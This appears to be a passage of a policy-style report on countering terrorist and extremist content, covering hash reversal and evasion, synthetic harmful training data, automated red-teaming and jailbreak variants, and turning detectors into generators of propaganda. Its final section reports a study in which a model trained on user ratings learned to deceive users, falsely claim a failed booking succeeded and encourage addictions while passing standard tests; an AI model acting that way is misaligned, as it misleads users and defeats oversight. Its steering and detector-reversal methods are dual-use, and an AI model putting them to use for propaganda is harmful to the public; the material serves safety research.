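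The two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions do. In both, PhotoDNA leaked more information than PDQ, and the model could produce something that resembled the original face. Hawkes and colleagues counted this as a successful attack, while Madden and colleagues required a recognisable face. The results with varied photographs are more relevant to terrorist content, which includes landscapes, crowds, flags and text as well as faces, though one model's failure doesn't show that a better model would fail.

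*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) improves on earlier attacks on PhotoDNA. It gives a mathematical description that produced the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images, and uses it to recover the rough shapes in an image from its hash. Its attacks ran in seconds or minutes on a laptop in tests on varied images. CyberInsider reported that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of them affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use.

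*Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) reports high-quality reconstructions using a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. But it attacks learned hashes used for image search, not PDQ or PhotoDNA. The method also selects images partly by whether they belong to the right category, so a convincing result may be a different image from the same category.

GIFCT's statement is therefore wrong for PhotoDNA and too confident for PDQ. How much this affects the database depends on which hashes it contains. Thorley listed PhotoDNA among its methods in 2023, while the current GIFCT page lists PDQ and TMK as examples of perceptual hashes. None of the reversal studies tested the video or text hashes.

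Even so, reversing a hash gives a propagandist very little, because the original image is easy to find and the reconstruction is a blurred guess. A PDQ hash is 32 bytes and a PhotoDNA hash is 144, far too little to store a photograph, so a generator has to invent most of the detail. The risk is greater for people whose private pictures have been hashed. Hawkes and colleagues were mainly concerned with Take It Down, a service that lets people submit hashes of sexual images taken of them as children. Even a rough reconstruction could be a serious violation for these people.

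Hawkes and colleagues recommend private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Madden and colleagues suggest randomly flipping some of a hash's bits. Flipping 10% noticeably changed the reconstructed faces. But an exact copy's hash would then differ from its database entry by about 10%, so ordinary edits would be more likely to prevent a match.

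### Missed copies and false matches

Altered copies are a more immediate problem. In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) found that PhotoDNA is robust to compression but less robust to some other changes. Madden and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested three hashes on 1,000 photos. Compression never changed more than 30% of the bits in any of the hashes, but another routine edit changed more than 30% in at least 96% of the photos. People who repost a video may therefore avoid a match without meaning to.

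Deliberate attacks can be harder to notice, because the altered image looks almost the same as the original. Madden and colleagues allowed an attacker to compute up to 5,000 hashes per image. Their best attack changed more than 30% of the hash's bits for 92% of images with PhotoDNA, but only 1% with PDQ. They concluded that PDQ was robust, though they noted that earlier researchers had succeeded 73% of the time using up to 8 million hashes. The limit of 5,000 makes sense for a secret hash function, but Facebook has published PDQ's code, so an attacker can compute as many hashes as they like and would probably succeed on more than 1% of images.

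An attacker can also make a harmless file match a harmful one. Madden and colleagues failed in every attempt when the two hashes had to be within 10% of each other. Deryck and colleagues later used their understanding of how PhotoDNA works to produce different images with exactly the same hash. Somebody could use such images to get an innocent person's account flagged or to waste reviewers' time. The attacker would need to know a hash in the database, but having a well-known propaganda file would probably be enough. A reviewer who opens the flagged file should see that it is harmless, so the damage depends on whether the platform checks its matches.

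### When a wrong entry spreads

Companies can also add the wrong file themselves. In 2022, feedback from one company led another to recheck two hashes it had added. The hashes represented a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit, so the company removed them. Until then, any member using those hashes could have flagged the video.

GIFCT can't check entries itself because it never sees the files, so it depends on its members to find mistakes. In 2022 it asked several of them to review random samples of hashes they had added, and they reported no significant quality problems. But these companies were checking their own work, and they had already deleted the original files for some hashes. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes a later project with START, an American terrorism research consortium, that recommended ways to make the database more accurate and transparent.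 GIFCT planned to adopt recommendations from the project during 2025.

Members can also comment on each other's hashes, but only about 2% had feedback at the end of 2025, most of it positive. In 2022, 6% of the hashes with feedback had a comment that the material didn't belong in the database. In the 2023 report, the share was less than 0.01%, perhaps because companies had removed disputed hashes or because GIFCT had changed how it counted. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for hashes without feedback, since companies don't choose hashes for comment at random.

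Each company decides what to do when content matches a shared hash, so adding a hash doesn't automatically remove anything from other platforms. This should stop many errors from spreading. But the Global Network Initiative warns that smaller platforms have less capacity to review matches, and that Muslims and speakers of minority languages are among those more likely to suffer wrongful enforcement. Even a correct entry can lead to a wrongful removal, because a news report or human rights archive may contain the same footage as a propaganda video, and the hash doesn't record why somebody posted it.

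### New variants from generative AI

Hash matching only works on material that somebody has already found. Generative AI could worsen this weakness by producing many versions of the same message, each different enough to need its own hash. A propagandist could make another version with almost no effort, while a company would still have to find it, check it and add its hash to the database.

GIFCT's figures show no sign of such a flood so far. Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, roughly 5% of the total. The number of distinct items rose from about 390,000 at the end of 2023 to 408,000 two years later, while the number of distinct videos fell from 96,000 to 79,000. This is weak evidence, because a variant that nobody notices never enters the database. To find new material, companies need user reports, human investigators or detectors that learn from examples.

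## Synthetic harmful data and the models that write it

The most dangerous kinds of text are often the hardest to collect. In *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026), only 27 of 16,431 tweets from a German right-wing extremist network were labelled as glorifying violence. Real messages may also be private, and merely possessing terrorist material can be a crime in some countries.

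Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that safety training makes harmful answers rarer, which leaves teams that build guard models with fewer examples to train on. Many teams therefore have a language model write the examples, which means finding or making a generator that will write what most chatbots should refuse.

### Anthropic's pipeline

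The most detailed public account of such a pipeline is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), which describes guard models that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't cover propaganda or manipulation, but a team could follow the same steps for either.

The process starts with a "constitution", a written list of rules defining what is harmful and what is harmless. The version for chemical weapons classes obtaining, making and using the most tightly controlled chemicals as harmful, and topics such as cooking, common medicines and school chemistry as harmless. Serious crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as hacking and fraud, also count as harmless, because this detector is only supposed to catch content about chemical weapons.

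A language model then writes requests that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model looks for refusals and removes them. Sharma and colleagues found that leftover refusals can make the detector worse, presumably because a polite refusal gets labeled "harmful".

Next, the team multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the surrounding instructions and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It can also combine these changes. For one version, the team added attacks from automated red-teaming, in which a model reads about known kinds of jailbreak and invents new ones. Finally, the team adds ordinary harmless requests from contractors, not from users' conversations.

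The harmful text comes from what the paper calls a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse. Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes generating the data "with the help of Claude". The paper doesn't name the version that wrote the training data, but it names a helpful-only Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the source of answers for checking test prompts, so a version of Claude without its refusals probably wrote the training answers too.

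Two detectors learn from this data. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer while the guarded model is still writing it. The second has to judge unfinished text, but the labels only describe finished answers. Its training minimises

loss = *λL* + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

where *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *p*ₜ is the detector's estimate after *t* tokens (words or parts of words). BCE, or binary cross-entropy, grows as the estimate gets further from the label, and the sum runs over every token in the answer. *L* measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and *λ* sets how much that counts. The result is that the innocent opening of a harmful answer gets the label "harmful" too.

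Anthropic revised the system in January 2026 but kept this way of making data. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two detectors with one that evaluates each answer together with the request, and found that the existing detector for requests could do this without any special training. They also added probes, which are classifiers that need little compute because they use the guarded model's internal activations. They trained the probes with a method that gives most weight to the tokens that matter most, so a probe can classify an opening as harmless until the text after it turns harmful.

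### What the rules and variations gained

Sharma and colleagues trained detectors with and without the examples written from the harmless rules, keeping the contractors' harmless requests in both cases. Including the examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. A detector that distinguishes school chemistry from weapons chemistry gives harmless requests lower scores, so the team can lower the threshold and catch more attacks without flagging more harmless requests.

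Better harmless data probably also explains much of the fall in wrongful refusals. An early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a real product. An improved version covering the same types of weapon refused about 1.74%. But the team expanded the harmless rules, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of variation at the same time, so the effect of each change is unknown.

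For the chemical weapons version, the researchers tested the detectors on jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data. Fewer than 5% succeeded, compared with 86% when Claude had only its own safety training. The detectors increased refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. However, the jailbreak attempts were also synthetic, and human attackers later found ways to bypass the detectors.

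The errors were also very uneven. The detectors wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from one standard exam set but 26% from a much harder set written for specialists. A detector can therefore seem harmless to almost all its users and still be a nuisance to chemists. An extremism detector could be a similar nuisance to historians and journalists, and its rules would be harder to write because whether a video is propaganda may depend on who posted it and why, while a chemistry rule can name a controlled chemical.

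### Models that attack models

Automated red-teaming is older than Anthropic's pipeline. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a detector of offensive language to grade the replies. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies, far more than people could have found by hand. In some experiments they used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. The chatbot then gave offensive replies more often, but the questions became less varied.

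The method only finds failures that the existing detector can recognise, and it can also produce poor training data. Sharma and colleagues found that adding automated attacks improved their first detectors. They left these attacks out of the chemical weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples generated this way had been too close to the harmful ones and had made the data noisier.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) starts from attacks that people have already used. When a new kind of jailbreak appears, a model writes many variants of it for other harmful requests, and the team retrains its guard model on them. The researchers tested this on six kinds of attack. For each, they took one successful example and had Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, attempt 1,000 variants.

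After retraining, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average without the variants and about 1.3% with them. This is a good comparison because the researchers repeated the original examples until both training sets were the same size, so the gain came from variety rather than quantity. They also set the threshold to keep refusals at their original rate. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped somewhat, but less consistently than writing more of them.

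Rapid Response still depends on somebody noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too late when a single answer could cause serious harm. The method seems better suited to propaganda, where one missed post usually does limited damage. The retraining set is also a collection of attempted jailbreaks, and an attacker who obtained it could try thousands of them on other companies' models.

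### Synthetic tweets for rare classes

Steigerwald and colleagues used synthetic data to fill gaps in a real collection. They were competing in a 2026 German contest to detect four kinds of harmful content: calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, violence-related statements and criminal defamation. GPT-5.4, a commercial OpenAI model, wrote 2,634 extra tweets for the rare classes after seeing a description of the classes and a few real examples. For a class with *n* real tweets, the team planned to add

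min(1000 − *n*, 3*n*)

This brings each class closer to 1,000 examples, but synthetic tweets never make up more than three quarters of a class. The final counts are often slightly lower because the team removed duplicates and malformed text.

| Class | Real tweets | Synthetic tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for violence | 197 | 571 |
| Agitation against the democratic order | 143 | 400 |
| Readiness to use violence | 74 | 222 |
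| Calls to overthrow the government | 53 | 144 |
| Glorification of violence | 27 | 81 |

The team came first on all four tasks, but this is weak evidence that the synthetic tweets helped. Its system combined the votes of nine detectors on each task, and the researchers did not measure what the extra tweets contributed. They acknowledge that the tweets "may add little" and could reproduce the generator's style. The team won the task on calls to action without generating synthetic tweets for it, although some of the detectors it used there had been trained on synthetic tweets written for other tasks.

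The violence task remained hard, with a macro-F1 of 54.84 out of 100. The 81 synthetic tweets about glorification probably include few ways of glorifying violence that are missing from the 27 real ones.

### Steering a model towards harmful text

Teams can also change the model's internal activations as it writes, without changing the request. In activation steering, researchers compare the activations for examples that do and don't show some trait, then shift the model's activations in the direction of the difference. This needs few examples. Deshpande and colleagues used 128 pairs for each of four traits: toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a supplied document.

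They trained detectors on the resulting text and compared them with detectors trained on text from a model simply prompted to misbehave. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. At its best, steering produced better detectors than prompting for three of the four traits.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because each trait had at least 28 steering runs and only one prompting run, so the best steering run had many more chances to get lucky. Across all the experiments, only 41 of 136 steering set-ups beat prompting. For hallucination, only two of 28 did, which could easily be chance. Steering never beat prompting on toxicity, the trait closest to hate speech and extremism.

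Stronger steering made the text show the trait more clearly, but it also made the text less coherent and usually more repetitive across the whole set. The smaller of the two models mostly wrote shorter answers as steering increased, while the larger one wrote longer answers. A detector trained on such data could learn to treat length as a sign of harm and then fail on real examples.

Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing settings by a harmonic mean,

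*H* = 3 / (1/*S* + 1/*C* + 1/*D*)

where *S* is how well the text shows the trait, *C* is its coherence and *D* is its diversity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One poor score pulls *H* down sharply. Text scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.63 but an *H* of only 0.25. In the main experiments, *H* was a modest guide to how good the detector would be, with correlations of at most 0.49.

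The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters to the larger one's 32 billion, also wrote more useful text overall. It did significantly better in eight of 16 comparisons and worse in two. The researchers tested only one family of models, but if the finding holds more widely, a team could often use a small generator that would do little harm if it leaked.

Whatever the method, the safest check is to test the detector on real examples. Steigerwald and colleagues kept synthetic tweets out of their validation and test data for this reason. If the same generator writes both the training and the test examples, a detector can score very well by learning the phrases the generator uses most often.

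### Grover and the case for releasing a generator

Some researchers have argued that making a text generator available to everyone helps defenders. The best-known case is Grover, which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues presented in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). Grover could write a complete news article from a headline, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The researchers compared their work to computer security, where defenders build an attack themselves to study it.

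The researchers then tried to tell Grover's articles from real ones. The best detectors based on other models were right 73% of the time, while one based on Grover itself was right 92% of the time. They concluded that strong generators should be public, and they released Grover.

The detector detected machine-written text rather than false claims, so it would label an honest article written with a model's help as fake and miss a lie written by a person. Many of its flags could also be wrong if machine-written articles were rare. If 1% of articles were machine-written and the detector misclassified 8% of both machine-written and human-written articles, only about one flagged article in ten would be machine-written.

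Later that year, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, a language model it had at first held back because of concerns about misuse. It also released a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text. OpenAI built the detector on RoBERTa, a different model that isn't designed to write text. This weakened the argument for releasing Grover, because defenders could manage with samples of a generator's output and didn't need the generator itself. OpenAI also published such samples.

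A generator's owner can therefore give other researchers much of what they need by sharing samples of its output, without letting anyone else run it. Samples go out of date when new generators appear, and researchers can't use them to try out new requests. But samples are much less useful than the generator to a propagandist, who wants text about this week's news. Grover's release matters little now because ordinary chatbots write better articles than Grover did.

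### What a leaked generator offers

A leaked generator is more useful to a propagandist than the examples it produced. The German team has published its 2,634 tweets, and anyone can copy them, but they are short and in German, and they imitate a single network. A generator can write about new events, adapt a message to different readers, translate it and answer replies.

The theft of Anthropic's helpful-only model would be especially serious because it is a general assistant with no training to refuse. A thief who got its weights could use it for fraud or weapons as easily as for propaganda. A small model that only writes hateful tweets would be far less useful to a thief. Teams can limit the damage by using the weakest generator that produces good training data and by restricting who can run a stronger one.

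How much a stolen model would help a propagandist depends on what people can already download. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, counted 368,944 text-generating models on the website Hugging Face on 26 May 2026. The count overstates the choice, since many of these models are small or are minor variations on others, but a propagandist needs only one good model. CSIS thinks the newest ones are probably not far behind the big companies' models.

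For ordinary propaganda, a stolen generator would therefore add very little. It could add more in technical fields, where a somewhat better model may correct mistakes that a weaker one would miss. A generator trained on a private archive could also add more, because it might reproduce a group's coded language, or even real people's messages, better than any public model.

### How readily models help

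Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026) announced the results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which is meant to measure what current models will give a would-be attacker. The organisation put almost 2,500 questions to 27 leading models, sending each question as a single message in English with no follow-up.

The models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of responses began with a refusal but then gave the harmful content anyway. About a third of all responses provided "usable uplift", meaning help beyond what someone could easily find with a web search. Models refused around 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms.

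Two of the 27 models were open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. They raise the overall average. If every model got the same number of questions and all the answers from these two counted as usable help, the share for the other 25 would be about 28%, which is still high for models that are supposed to refuse.

When Tech Against Terrorism presented the same request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. This is hard to fix because a model that sees only the message can't distinguish a real research team, like the German one that asked GPT-5.4 for extremist tweets, from a propagandist who copies its wording. Stricter refusals would therefore also push honest researchers towards models with no safeguards.

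Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because it used no jailbreaks and tested only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on its list. That is a fair description of how often the models comply, since a determined user would try again after a refusal. It is less clear that the results are a floor for real-world harm, because nobody tried to carry out a plan using the answers, and a model that always complies may still give bad advice.

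### What extremists do with generative AI

Extremists are using these tools. CSIS reports that a group affiliated with al-Qaeda has offered workshops on making visual propaganda with AI, and that the Islamic State's branch in Khorasan has reportedly held AI training courses since 2023. Synthetic newsreaders have also presented the branch's attacks as news to its supporters. In a more worrying case, Indian investigators reportedly said that a man accused over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making explosives.

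Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 publicly known cases where somebody used AI to help plan or carry out terrorism or other extremist or mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that attackers use AI, but not how many of the attacks would have failed or never happened without it, because attackers may have had other sources of help, as the man in Delhi did with YouTube.

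In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without giving them fundamentally new abilities. They accept that it makes propaganda faster and cheaper to produce and helps with research on targets. But terrorists could already do both and tend to prefer simple, reliable tools to advanced ones. The Provisional IRA, for example, used a cheap timer made to remind drivers about their parking meters.

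Their case is strongest on propaganda. People are hard to persuade, and they ignore most of what they see. Governments, anti-extremist groups and everyone else can now produce more content too, so terrorists face more competition for the same attention. Followers may also think less of a movement that uses a machine to write its messages. Glazzard and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem for jihadist groups, which care greatly about religious authority.

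Its argument is weaker on whether generative AI could help with attacks. The researchers rely partly on two lists of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists, and they acknowledge that nobody has properly tested either list. Generative AI also meets several of the criteria because it is cheap, widely available and easy to use. The researchers mainly argue that advanced weapons still require skill and materials that a chatbot can't supply. This is a good reason to doubt the worst scenarios, but a simple attack requires much less of both.

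CSIS expects the overall effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", modestly improving the competence of less capable attackers. That fits the evidence better than either extreme. Serious harm is still possible, because lone attackers often fail through inexperience, and a small improvement could be enough for some to succeed. Broekaret and Clarke, writing about the Islamic State, similarly find that AI only moderately worsens the more likely threats, such as propaganda and planning, but warn that small gains can add up over time. Easily produced propaganda can also burden platforms even if it persuades no one, because they still have to find and review it.

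## Turning a detector to generation or surveillance

It takes little new engineering to use a detector for generation or surveillance. Someone who gets hold of a detector can improve a generator by using the detector's scores to find which of the generator's outputs look most like propaganda. Whoever runs a detector can also use it for surveillance by ranking people instead of posts.

### How a score guides a generator

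Bayes' rule explains why a score is enough. If *x* is a text and *a* is a label such as "extremist", then

p(*x* | *a*) = p(*x*) × p(*a* | *x*) / p(*a*)

Here p(*x*) is the probability that the generator writes the text, and p(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the label applies to the text, which a well-calibrated detector's score estimates. Since p(*a*) is the same for every text, the probability of a text given the label is proportional to p(*x*) times the score. Suppose a generator writes one reply nine times as often as another, but the detector scores the common reply 0.1 and the rare one 0.9. After weighting by the score, the two are equally likely. A defender can use the same detector to favor harmless text by weighting by one minus the score.

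The simplest way to use a detector for generation is to generate many texts and keep the one with the highest score. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes ranking samples this way. Ranking requires only the scores, so anyone who can query a detector freely can do it. If 5% of a generator's texts have the wanted quality, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of including at least one, and 100 have a 99% chance. The method fails if the generator never writes such texts.

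Steering the generator word by word gets around this. *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models* (2022) describes methods that apply Bayes' rule to each next word:

p(next word | text so far, *a*) ∝ p(next word | text so far) × p(*a* | text so far and next word)

Using a detector to steer text as it is being generated requires one that can judge unfinished text. A detector trained only on complete posts may do this badly, but Anthropic's guard model for answers already judges unfinished text.

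Dathathri and colleagues calculate which small changes to the generator's internal activations would raise the classifier's score, make those changes, and then let the generator choose a word. This avoids scoring every possible next word. Their sentiment classifier has only about 1,000 parameters, compared with 345 million in the generator. They also made text less toxic by pushing the activations away from what a toxicity detector recognises, and pushing towards it would only require changing a sign. However, the classifier uses the activations of one particular generator as input, so someone who stole a platform's detector would usually have to retrain it to use it this way with a different model.

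The score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The generator writes texts, the detector scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the reward is the logarithm of the score, training maximises

E[log p(*a* | *x*)] − KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

where *q* is the generator being trained, *p* is the original, E is the average over texts that *q* writes, and KL measures how far *q* has moved from *p*. The best possible *q* is p(*x* | *a*), the same distribution that Bayes' rule gives. But once training is over, the generator no longer needs the detector, so cutting off access to the detector doesn't undo the harm.

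In each case, the generator learns to produce text that the detector scores highly, including text the detector misclassifies. Dathathri and colleagues warn that optimising for the score alone quickly produces unrealistic text that fools the classifier, so their method also keeps the output close to ordinary language. An attacker with a poor detector would have the same problem.

### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, steer a generator with two other language models. One, the expert, has learned from text with the wanted quality, and the other, the anti-expert, from text with the opposite quality. Each model gives every possible next word a logit, a raw number that a function called softmax turns into a probability. DExperts combines them as

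probabilities = softmax(*z* + *α*(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻))

where *z* is the base model's logit, *z*⁺ the expert's and *z*⁻ the anti-expert's. The number *α* sets how strongly the two extra models influence the result. Suppose the base model is choosing between one polite word and one rude word, and has no preference:

| | Polite word | Rude word |
|---|---|---|
| Base logit | 1 | 1 |
| Expert logit | 1.5 | 0.5 |
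| Anti-expert logit | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Combined logit when *α* = 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Probability when *α* = 2 | 98% | 2% |
| Combined logit when *α* = −2 | −1 | 3 |
| Probability when *α* = −2 | 2% | 98% |

The same three models produce polite or rude text depending on one minus sign.

The expert and anti-expert in this example together amount to a detector, though there is no separate one. If polite and rude texts are equally common, and the two models describe them accurately, the probability that the expert assigns to a whole text divided by the probability that the anti-expert assigns to it equals the odds that the text is polite.

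Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 toxic comments and the expert on about 1.4 million harmless ones, then had the combined system continue 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each. With GPT-2 alone, at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic for 52% of prompts. With *α* set to 2, that share fell to 12.8%, and the text became only slightly less fluent. The method also reduced the share from 51.5% to 11.1% on a version of GPT-3 that the researchers could access only through OpenAI's interface, which gave them probabilities for the 100 most likely words.

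A commercial toxicity detector produced these figures. Human raters found a smaller difference, judging DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic.

DExperts reduced toxicity much more than the method of Dathathri and colleagues, which left the figure almost unchanged at 51.8% in the same tests. GeDi, which applies Bayes' rule to each next word, lowered it to 21.7%, but with much less fluent text. Word-by-word steering can therefore work, but how well depends on the method.

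The main results in the DExperts paper don't include a test with the toxicity sign reversed. The evidence that reversal works comes from the paper's sentiment experiments. Starting from neutral prompts, GPT-2 wrote positive text half the time. DExperts raised that share to 94% with *α* at 3.2 and lowered it to 4% with *α* at −3.2.

The researchers also tested DExperts on prompts that strongly favoured one sentiment. For some of these, all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative, so selecting the most positive one would not have produced a positive text. With DExperts, 36% of continuations of these prompts were positive. On prompts that GPT-2 almost always continued positively, DExperts made 64% of continuations negative. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to turn a positive text negative than the reverse. If toxicity works the same way, which they did not test, an attacker would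 find it easier to make a model's output toxic than a defender would to detoxify it.

DExperts acknowledges that somebody could use its technique to write extremist text. Anyone with the toxic anti-expert could generate such text from it directly, though, and using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed is easier still. Steering is more useful to somebody who has a strong general model and a small collection of text in the style they want. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics card were enough to reduce toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. COUNTER, the set of radical posts described earlier, has about four times as many posts in English alone. But imitating one group's ideology and coded language would probably take more examples, because toxicity is a cruder quality.

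### Drug discovery in reverse

The best-known case of reversing a harm predictor comes from chemistry. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to talk about how people might misuse its software. The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and scores them, normally using toxicity data to avoid dangerous ones. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues used it to search for toxic molecules instead.

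The program produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which it predicted to be more toxic than an existing nerve agent. Urbina said the work was no different from what the company had done before. The team didn't make or test any of the molecules, and decided against narrowing the list further by computer. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had demonstrated the threat.

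Critics agreed that the reversal was easy but doubted that it mattered much. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be in practice. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, wrote that anyone in the field already knew a model for avoiding toxicity could be used to seek it instead, for about $100 of computing. But such a model can't reliably predict whether anyone could make a given substance at a reasonable cost, and a weapon also needs physical properties that the model ignores. Von Csefalvay also saw no need for new nerve agents, because the existing ones are lethal enough.

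Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University was more worried, because producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons programme. Whether it would is unclear, since nobody has done further work on the list. The critics are right that a predicted molecule is not a weapon, but a list of candidates might save some time for a programme that already had skilled chemists.

The comparison with text holds for the method. In both cases, a developer builds a score to avoid something harmful, and reversing the score's sign makes the system search for it instead. But a molecule still has to be made and tested, while a post is finished once it is generated, so the critics' main objection is much weaker for propaganda. Their other objection, that nobody needs new agents, is stronger for propaganda because it is already plentiful.

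A chemical toxicity model tries to predict harm to the body, while an extremism detector predicts whether a reviewer would call a text extremist. A propagandist would learn little from the detector's score about whether anyone would believe the text. Text written to maximise that score would probably be blatant, and platforms would find it easier to remove. A score based on how text changes people's minds would be a closer match to the toxicity model.

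### Rewarding persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built such a score. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

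The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, they used this reward model to pick the reply predicted to be most persuasive from 12 or 20 candidates. They also trained models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, and told one large model to make things up. The table shows the results for open-weight versions of Llama 3.1, in percentage points.

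| What the researchers did | Change in persuasion | Change in share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chose the replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Trained the model on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Told the largest model to use made-up information | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the smallest Llama, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, averaging 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and left the reward model with less to choose from.

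A persuasive model that fits on a good laptop is a concern, but the data behind it was expensive, and few propagandists could run tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A leaked reward model would save them that work, which makes it more valuable than most extremism detectors. This reward model runs on OpenAI's servers, so outsiders can't simply download it, although the researchers have published their code and replication materials.

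Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. The most quoted figures, 29.7% inaccurate claims against an average of 16%, come from the most persuasive set-ups, which combined several methods. Telling the model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive, but giving more information did seem to help. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and models that made more claims also got more of them wrong.

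A reversed manipulation detector would probably be a poor substitute for a persuasion reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructing a model to give facts and evidence worked best, while moral reframing and a canvassing technique based on sympathetic conversation did worse than simply asking the model to be persuasive. The Google DeepMind study likewise found no clear gain in persuasion from extra manipulative cues. Rewarding a model for appeals to fear and guilt would produce more of those appeals but might not persuade more people.

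Persuasion can still be harmful when it relies on apparent facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory substantially, as well as lower it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened their ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. For this kind of harm, checking facts may work better than looking for manipulative language.

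It is less clear how much this matters outside experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing people's views, and was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. Yet Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that nothing similar has shown up in the real world, and Linch (2026) reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. A likely reason is that researchers pay participants for their attention. Conversations in the 2025 experiments averaged nine minutes, and someone scrolling past a propaganda account has no reason to argue politics with it for that long.

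### Training against a judge

A company may train a model to be persuasive without meaning harm, for example by rewarding it when users give a thumbs up. It could then use a manipulation detector to filter bad behaviour out of the training data. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this works.

Researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in four simulated situations: therapy-like conversations, ticket booking, advice about risky choices, and political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model on the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process.

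The model learned to exploit the ratings within a few rounds. It encouraged users' addictions, agreed with extreme political views, and told people that a failed booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved properly with the rest. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and flattery barely changed.

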